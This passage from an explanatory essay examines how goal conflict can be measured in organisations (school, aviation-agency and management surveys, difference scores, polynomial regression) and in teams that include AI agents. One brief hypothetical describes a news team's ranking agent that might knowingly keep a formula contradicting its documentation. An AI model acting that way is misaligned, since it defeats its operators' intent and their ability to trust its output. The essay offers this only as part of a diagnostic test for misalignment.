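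The same is true of the war that breaks out half the time. It would not happen if South knew North's strength. It also would not happen if the land were worth only 10 to each side, because even a strong North would then lose 10 by fighting to win an average of 8. Divergent goals are necessary to the explanation here, but they cause a loss only in combination with something else.

Researchers can still calculate the share of variation in performance that goal conflict explains for a given set of groups, but that share depends on how the groups differ. Goals can explain hardly any of the variation in failure among the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, because the agents in each system had a common task. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, where experimenters varied the payoffs but not the structure, a payoff index explained 26% of the variation in cooperation rates. Neither result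 would apply to a group of companies or a new team of AI agents.

For a single failure, it is more useful to ask whether the agents would have done the same thing if they had known what it would lead to. The gardener would have, since she exaggerates on purpose, but the chef's assistant who salted the dish would not. With AI teams, researchers can often check this by rerunning the episode with the missing fact added. For example, they could show the news team's ranking agent the documentation and point out that its formula does the opposite of what the documentation says. If the agent corrected the formula, the original failure was probably due to missing information or inattention. If it understood the contradiction but kept the formula, its goals would be a much more likely explanation.

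## Can goal conflict be measured in real organisations?

Researchers can't rerun an episode in a school or a hospital with one fact changed, as they can with a team of AI agents, and have relied mostly on surveys that ask people how important various goals are. In these surveys, people who agree with their colleagues about goals tend to be happier at work, and companies whose managers agree tend to do better. But these links are weak and may partly come from how researchers calculated agreement. It is also unclear whose goals a survey should compare, because an organisation may not have a single goal.

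### What is an organisation's goal?

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a shifting coalition of people who want different things. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, such a coalition never fully settles its conflicts. It keeps working because each department pursues its own goals, managers attend to goals one at a time, and spare resources, or "slack", let the company meet demands that would otherwise compete.

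The population model gives each agent one goal per issue, so treating a whole organisation as one agent would hide conflicts between its departments. Treating each department as an agent is better, but the conflict value then depends on slack, meaning spare resources. If a hospital's heart and cancer departments each want a $300,000 scanner, their goals are fully compatible when the budget is $600,000 and mutually exclusive when it is $300,000.

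Goals can also compete when everyone shares all of them. *Content and process* describes a study in which firms that pursued more goals at once were less likely to improve their market share, costs or exports, though this was not true of revenue or profit margins. If everyone in a firm wanted both lower costs and a larger market share, the misalignment score would be 0, because it compares different agents' goals on the same issue and does not measure conflict between issues.

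In 1964 Herbert Simon argued that an organisation's goal is best seen as the whole set of constraints its decisions must satisfy. Suppose each operation at a hospital costs $10,000. The head of surgery wants to operate on as many patients as possible without spending more than $10 million. The finance director wants to spend as little as possible while treating at least 900 patients. Any plan for 900 to 1,000 operations satisfies both sets of constraints, so the two disagree only about where in that range to stop. Someone who labelled their goals "operate more" and "spend less" would probably call them mutually exclusive. If the finance director's minimum rose to 1,100, no plan would satisfy them both, but the labels would stay the same. The population model could represent this by treating each person's whole set of constraints as one goal, but someone would first have to identify all the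 constraints.

In 1961, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished between an organisation's official goals, which it announces, and its operative goals, which it actually pursues through its policies. Official goals are usually vague. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a university that wants to be "the school of first choice". Perrow argued that operative goals depend on who has power. In hospitals, his main example, trustees may dominate when the hospital needs money and public support, doctors when it needs medical skill, and administrators when coordination is the main difficulty.

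Kerr (1975) observes that official goals offend nobody, while operative goals specify where the money will come from. A survey about official goals will therefore tend to find more agreement than one about operative goals. Everyone at a hospital probably shares the goal of "excellent care", but many of them will disagree about whether to close the maternity ward to pay for a cancer centre.

### Agreement in schools and at an aviation agency

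For *Organizational Goal Congruence in Schools* (1989), Vancouver analysed questionnaires in which 14,721 American teachers and 364 principals rated the importance of 14 goals for their school, such as basic skills and athletic programmes, from 0 to 6. To compare two people, Vancouver squared the difference between their ratings of each goal, added up the squares and took the square root. This distance is 0 if their ratings are identical and about 22.4 if they choose opposite ends of the scale for every goal. The average distance between a teacher and the principal was 6.8, equivalent to a gap of 1.8 points on every goal. Between teachers at the same school, it was 6.0, or 1.6 points per goal.

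The table shows how agreement correlated with teachers' attitudes.

| Attitude | Agreement with the principal | Agreement with other teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Commitment to the school | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Intention to quit | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Having a say in decisions | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Stress | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Agreement with other teachers accounted for about 8% of the variation in job satisfaction, and agreement with the principal for less than 4%. Once Vancouver controlled for agreement with other teachers, agreement with the principal was almost unrelated to any of these attitudes.

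Vancouver and Neal Schmitt published results from the school data in 1991. *Organizational Goal Congruence and Job Attitudes Revisited* (Witt and Nye, 1992) reported a similar survey of 991 employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who rated five goals. In this survey, job satisfaction correlated more strongly with agreement with supervisors (0.33) than with agreement with fellow workers (0.29). When Witt and Nye controlled for the other kind of agreement, only agreement with supervisors still predicted higher satisfaction.

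The difference between the studies may come partly from measurement error. A principal who filled in the form carelessly would distort the score of every teacher in the school, while careless answers from individual teachers would mostly average out. Witt and Nye compared each worker with the average ratings of at least four supervisors, which would also have reduced the error.

Witt and Nye also asked employees how supportive the agency was and how much office politics affected it. Controlling for both reduced the correlation between job satisfaction and agreement with supervisors from 0.33 to 0.07. They suggest that agreement about goals may matter little compared with other conditions at work. But they had predicted that employees who shared their unit's goals would receive more support. If that is right, controlling for support removes part of the effect of agreement, and a survey taken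 at one time cannot show how much.

People's ratings can also be ambiguous. Vancouver's questionnaire did not specify whether to rate how important a goal was at the school or how important it should be. A teacher who thought the school neglected special education could reasonably have given it a 1 or a 6. Vancouver cites an earlier study in which the two kinds of rating put goals in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for teaching staff and 0.84 for administrators.

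### Do companies do better when their managers agree?

Management researchers use "strategic consensus" to mean managers' shared understanding of their organisation's strategy. Bragaw and Misangyi (2020) list studies in which consensus was associated with better performance, worse performance or neither, and agree with earlier researchers who attributed the inconsistency to confused definitions.

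*To agree or not to agree?* (Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues, 2011) combined 23 samples covering 2,089 management teams. The average correlation between consensus and performance was 0.18, or 0.22 after correction for imperfect measurement. The corrected figure corresponds to about 5% of the variation in performance. The correlation also varied widely, with the middle 80% of true values estimated to lie between −0.06 and 0.50.

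The corrected correlations depended on what the researchers had studied and how.

| Feature of the study | Correlation between consensus and performance (number of samples) |
|---|---|
| Which managers | Business-unit managers 0.33 (3); top managers 0.18 (16) |
| Subject of agreement | Strategic priorities 0.34 (9); means and ends 0.06 (7); other subjects 0.07 (7) |
| Market | Stable 0.33 (11); fast-changing 0.07 (11) |
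| Measure of consensus | Distance between managers' ratings 0.25 (10); spread of ratings 0.11 (9); other measures 0.36 (4) |
| Measure of performance | Subjective judgements 0.32 (15); objective figures 0.18 (6); both −0.06 (2) |

Agreement may help managers carry out a plan but make them slower to notice when it stops working. This would explain why consensus was more useful in stable markets. Kellermanns and colleagues also argue that top managers need different viewpoints to choose a strategy, while the managers below them need agreement to implement it. Their data fit this idea, but they don't treat the difference as settled because they had only three samples of business-unit managers.

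The results for performance measures call for more caution. Subjective ratings of performance often came from the managers themselves, and managers who get on well may both agree about strategy and rate their company highly. When only objective figures were used, the confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Success may also make agreement easier, so even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that consensus improved performance.

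Measures of consensus can give conflicting results for the same managers. Suppose one manager rates the importance of cost, quality and speed as 5, 6 and 7, and another rates them as 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between their ratings is a perfect 1, but the Euclidean distance is 6.9. Correlation is the better measure if the first manager just tends to use higher numbers, whereas distance is better if the second really cares less about all three goals.

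Two managers may also give "quality" the same rating while one means safer surgery and the other means shorter waiting times. *The Lack of Consensus About Strategic Consensus* (Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues, 2005) therefore recommended measures that allow for differences in how managers at different levels perceive strategy. In 2014, Murat Tarakci and colleagues introduced strategic consensus mapping, which measures agreement within teams separately from agreement between them. It can show that two departments each agree internally but have different goals, which a single average for the whole company would hide.

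### Two sevens and two twos

The distance Vancouver used is a kind of difference score. The psychologist Jeffrey Edwards has criticised these scores for decades, including in *Ten Difference Score Myths* (2001). A teacher and a principal who both rate a goal 7 out of 7 have a difference of zero, and so do a pair who both rate it 2, even though they share a lack of interest rather than a strong commitment. The difference score therefore can't show whether a shared commitment makes teachers happier.

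A difference score can also make agreement seem important when it has no effect. Suppose that every principal rates a goal 7, and that teachers who rate it higher are happier whatever their principal thinks. The teachers who rate it highest are also closest to their principal, so agreement will correlate perfectly with happiness.

Edwards recommends polynomial regression, which keeps the two ratings separate. If X is the teacher's rating, Y is the principal's and Z is the teacher's satisfaction, the equation is

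Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

Researchers estimate the six coefficients from the data. If they use the squared difference (X − Y)² instead, they assume that b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ equals b₅, and b₄ is −2 times b₃. With the full equation, they can test these assumptions.

The table shows three invented ways in which satisfaction could depend on the ratings.

| Teacher's rating, principal's rating | Difference | Only agreement matters | Agreement and shared commitment matter | Only the teacher's rating matters |
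|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 7, 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 2, 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

A difference score gives the first two rows the same value and the last two rows the same value, so it describes only the first of these possibilities correctly. Polynomial regression can distinguish all three.

Witt and Nye's results show how much this can matter. FAA supervisors gave all five goals higher average ratings than ordinary employees did, so an employee who rated everything highly would usually have been closer to the supervisors. Agreement with supervisors accounted for 11% of the variation in job satisfaction by itself. When Witt and Nye first took account of the ratings, agreement explained only another 1.7%. Vancouver and Schmitt had also found an increase of 1.7% in their school data. Agreement still predicted satisfaction, but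 much of its apparent importance at the FAA came from information already in the separate ratings. (Neither check used Edwards's full equation.)

When researchers have fitted the full equation to employees' and organisations' values, satisfaction has often departed from the ideal pattern, in which a match is equally good at any level. Edwards (2007), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, extends the criticism to scores that compare whole profiles of ratings, as Vancouver's does. Such a score can't show which goals matter. For example, it would hide the difference if disagreement over basic skills made teachers miserable but disagreement over athletics had no effect on them.

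Each goal adds five coefficients to a polynomial regression, so fitting a separate surface for each of Vancouver's 14 goals would require 70 coefficients and a constant. A survey of thousands of teachers might provide enough data to estimate them, but a survey of one company with 50 employees could not. Edwards (2009), in *Latent variable modeling in congruence research*, notes that polynomial regression assumes people's ratings contain no measurement error, and discusses models that relax this assumption. Polynomial regression also fits a smooth surface, so it can't exactly reproduce the sharp change of direction that absolute differences imply at the point of agreement. For these, Edwards and Parry (2018) use spline regression, which fits separate slopes on either side of that point.

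Polynomial regression shows how goals relate to an outcome, but it doesn't produce a conflict score. Measuring how far two people's goals differ still requires a difference score. Like other difference scores, the population model's score doesn't measure how much people care about a goal they share, so a group that cares passionately about a goal and a group that barely cares about it both score 0. Reporting the average weight beside the score would distinguish them.

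### The politics of government agencies

Political scientists can compare officials' preferences with those of the politicians they work for. In a study published in 2012, Joshua Clinton and colleagues used a survey of how senior US federal officials would have voted on measures before Congress. Because members of Congress had voted on the same measures and presidents had taken positions on them, the researchers could place all three groups on one left-to-right scale. They then estimated each agency's position from its executives' answers.

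This avoids some of the problems with importance ratings, because a vote for or against a bill means much the same thing whoever casts it. But a single political scale omits most of what an agency does. Two officials at opposite ends of the scale may agree on how often to inspect a bridge. In 2018 Mark Richardson, Clinton and David Lewis instead asked federal executives to judge the political leanings of agencies. Their method also covers agencies whose own officials don't reply, but it measures reputation, which may lag behind a change of staff.

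In 2023, Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu provided unusually direct evidence about performance. They matched federal personnel records to voter registrations and followed procurement officers through changes of president. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer's party differed from the president's. They compared the same officers under different presidents, so the result can't be explained by, for example, Democrats handling more difficult contracts. The researchers attribute it to lower morale. Party registration is only a rough guide to an officer's goals at work, but the change in political alignment came from elections rather than the officers' own actions. This is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys of teachers or managers.

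### Who counts as an agent?

A nurse belongs to a ward, the ward to a department and the department to a hospital, and any of these could count as an agent. Suppose 40 nurses want the operating theatre to close at five o'clock and 10 surgeons want it to stay open all evening. If each person is an agent and cares fully about the closing time, 400 of the 1,225 pairs conflict and the misalignment score is 0.33. If the nursing and surgery departments are the agents, the score is 1. If surgery then splits into two departments that both want the theatre open, the score falls to 0.67, although nobody's goal has changed.

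Chin and colleagues allow a group that sets goals to contain smaller groups that set their own, but this doesn't determine which level to measure. Vancouver, Millsap and Peters (1994) avoided choosing a single level in *Multilevel Analysis of Organizational Goal Congruence* by analysing data from 11,633 teachers and 298 principals with a statistical model that treats individuals and schools as separate levels.

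The level of analysis can affect the result considerably. In Vancouver's original analysis, a teacher's agreement with other teachers correlated with that teacher's satisfaction at 0.28, but a school's overall agreement correlated with its average satisfaction at 0.41. Averaging removes many of the personal reasons why one teacher is happier than another, so the higher figure doesn't mean that agreement matters more to each teacher.

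It makes sense to model a decision at the level where people make it. If the heads of department vote on the operating theatre's hours, the departments are the relevant agents. If nurses can each refuse evening shifts, their individual goals matter too.

### A principal and thirty teachers

Suppose a principal wants to extend the school day and all 30 teachers oppose it. Of the 465 pairs of people, only the 30 that include the principal are in conflict, so the misalignment score is 0.06. The score would be the same if one teacher wanted a longer day and the principal and the other 29 teachers opposed it. The school day may well get longer in the first case but probably won't in the second.

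The obvious remedy is to sample powerful agents more often. If the principal has half of all the authority in the school and the teachers share the rest equally, sampling in proportion to authority raises the score to 0.75 when the principal alone disagrees, and gives 0.04 when a single teacher does. Kierans and colleagues mention unequal sampling but advise against it because they want their model to help align AI more fairly. Fairness is a good reason not to count a principal's wishes as more important than a teacher's, but a weaker reason to ignore authority when predicting what a school will do.

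The figure of one half would also be hard to justify. A principal may control the timetable but depend on teachers' goodwill for everything that happens in class. Vancouver's approach needs no such figure because it reports agreement with the person in charge separately from agreement among everyone else. Kellermanns and colleagues similarly suggest measuring managers' distance from the chief executive when that person dominates decisions, and using other measures for groups of middle managers.

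### Goals that change

Cyert and March observed that a company under conflicting pressures to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers might first do one and then the other. A survey in either period could find everyone working towards the same goal, even though the conflict remained and might resurface as soon as the company had to do both at once.

Conditions can also change how strongly people pursue a goal. *Content and process* describes a study of airlines deciding whether to change their fleets. Airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low, even though replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive. The review attributes this to the fear that an accident could put an already struggling company out of business. A weight for safety measured when profits are high could therefore be too low when profits fall.

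Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model measures misalignment at a single point in time, and suggest repeating the calculation over time. This would reveal changes, but not whether a department had abandoned a goal or was waiting for its turn to pursue it. It would help to ask managers what they are working on now and, separately, what they would refuse to give up if the budget fell by a tenth.

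### People who hide their goals

People may have good reasons not to tell a researcher what they want. Eisenhardt (1988) cites a study of a British retail firm in which people withheld information, controlled agendas and secretly formed coalitions. Members of such coalitions are unlikely to describe their aims in a staff survey.

People may not feel safe answering honestly even in an anonymous survey. In Vancouver's study, the principals handed out the questionnaires, collected them and posted them to the researchers. Teachers who disagreed with their principal could have shifted their answers towards what they thought the principal wanted. This could lower schools' conflict scores and also rank the schools in the wrong order, because agreement would look highest where teachers were most afraid to disagree.

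Having outsiders collect the forms would help. For sensitive questions, researchers can also use randomised response. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its staff oppose a merger. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. If 60% say "yes", about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the staff oppose the merger.

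If the rest support the merger and everyone cares fully about it, these shares are enough to calculate a misalignment score of 0.32. But the coin adds so much noise that, with 100 employees, the estimate of 20% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The method also doesn't reveal which employees hold which goals, so it can't show whether the same people oppose each other on several issues.

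Researchers can use evidence that people produced for another purpose, as Spenkuch, Teso and Xu did with voter registrations. Employees have little reason to change their registration to influence a study they know nothing about. But such records rarely show what people want at work.

### Scores that become targets

Kerr describes reward systems that encourage the behaviour they are supposed to prevent. Universities, for example, hope professors won't neglect teaching but reward them mainly for research. Something similar could happen if an organisation paid managers for low conflict scores.

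Suppose 25 teachers support a new reading programme and 5 oppose it, which gives a misalignment score of 0.29. The principal could lower the score to 0 by persuading the five opponents, by getting rid of them or, more easily, by changing the survey question. If the survey asked whether teachers wanted children to read well, all 30 would agree, and the score would be 0 even though five of them still opposed the programme.

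An organisation could make its scores harder to manipulate by having outsiders choose the questions and by including people who recently left. It could also use the scores to find disputes but not to decide pay. Employees could still give safe answers if they thought honest ones would harm their manager or themselves.

Organisations also weigh outside ratings against other concerns. *Content and process* reports that firms with both poor profits and poor scores on a public rating of corporate governance were the least likely to adopt the practices it rewarded. A regulator that published conflict scores might therefore have the least influence on the organisations in the most trouble.

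### Staff and AI agents together

Counting two copies of an AI program as one agent barely changed the housing cooperative's misalignment score, but the choice can matter far more when there are many copies. Suppose 20 doctors at a clinic want longer appointments, and the clinic's AI agent is instructed to fit in as many patients as possible. If the AI system counts as one agent, 20 of 210 pairs conflict and the score is 0.10. If the clinic runs a separate copy for each doctor and each copy counts as an agent, 400 of 780 pairs conflict and the score is 0.51, even though appointments could be the same length in both cases.

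Counting decisions may be more informative than counting agents. The clinic could record what share of appointments the AI system schedules without approval and how often doctors overrule it. Authority is easier to observe here than in a school, because software permissions specify what an AI agent can do, and logs can record what it did. But if doctors nearly always accept the system's suggestions, it may have considerable influence without formal authority.

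Goals can also change more suddenly. A manager can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in a minute, and a new version of the underlying model may follow the same instructions differently. An annual survey would be too slow, so the clinic would need to test the system's choices after each change. It would also have to decide whose goals to compare those choices with. If management wants shorter appointments, the scheduling agent may be perfectly aligned with management, its principal, and the conflict is then between management and the doctors.

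The results from Vancouver's teachers and Witt and Nye's FAA employees may not carry over to such a workplace. Disagreement with colleagues might make people unhappy because they have to argue with them in person, which doesn't happen with scheduling software. But doctors might resent software more than a colleague because they can't negotiate with it. The clinic can't assign goals to its doctors at random, but it could test this by randomly varying the scheduling agent's instructions from week to week and comparing the doctors' satisfaction, how often they overrule the agent and how long patients wait.
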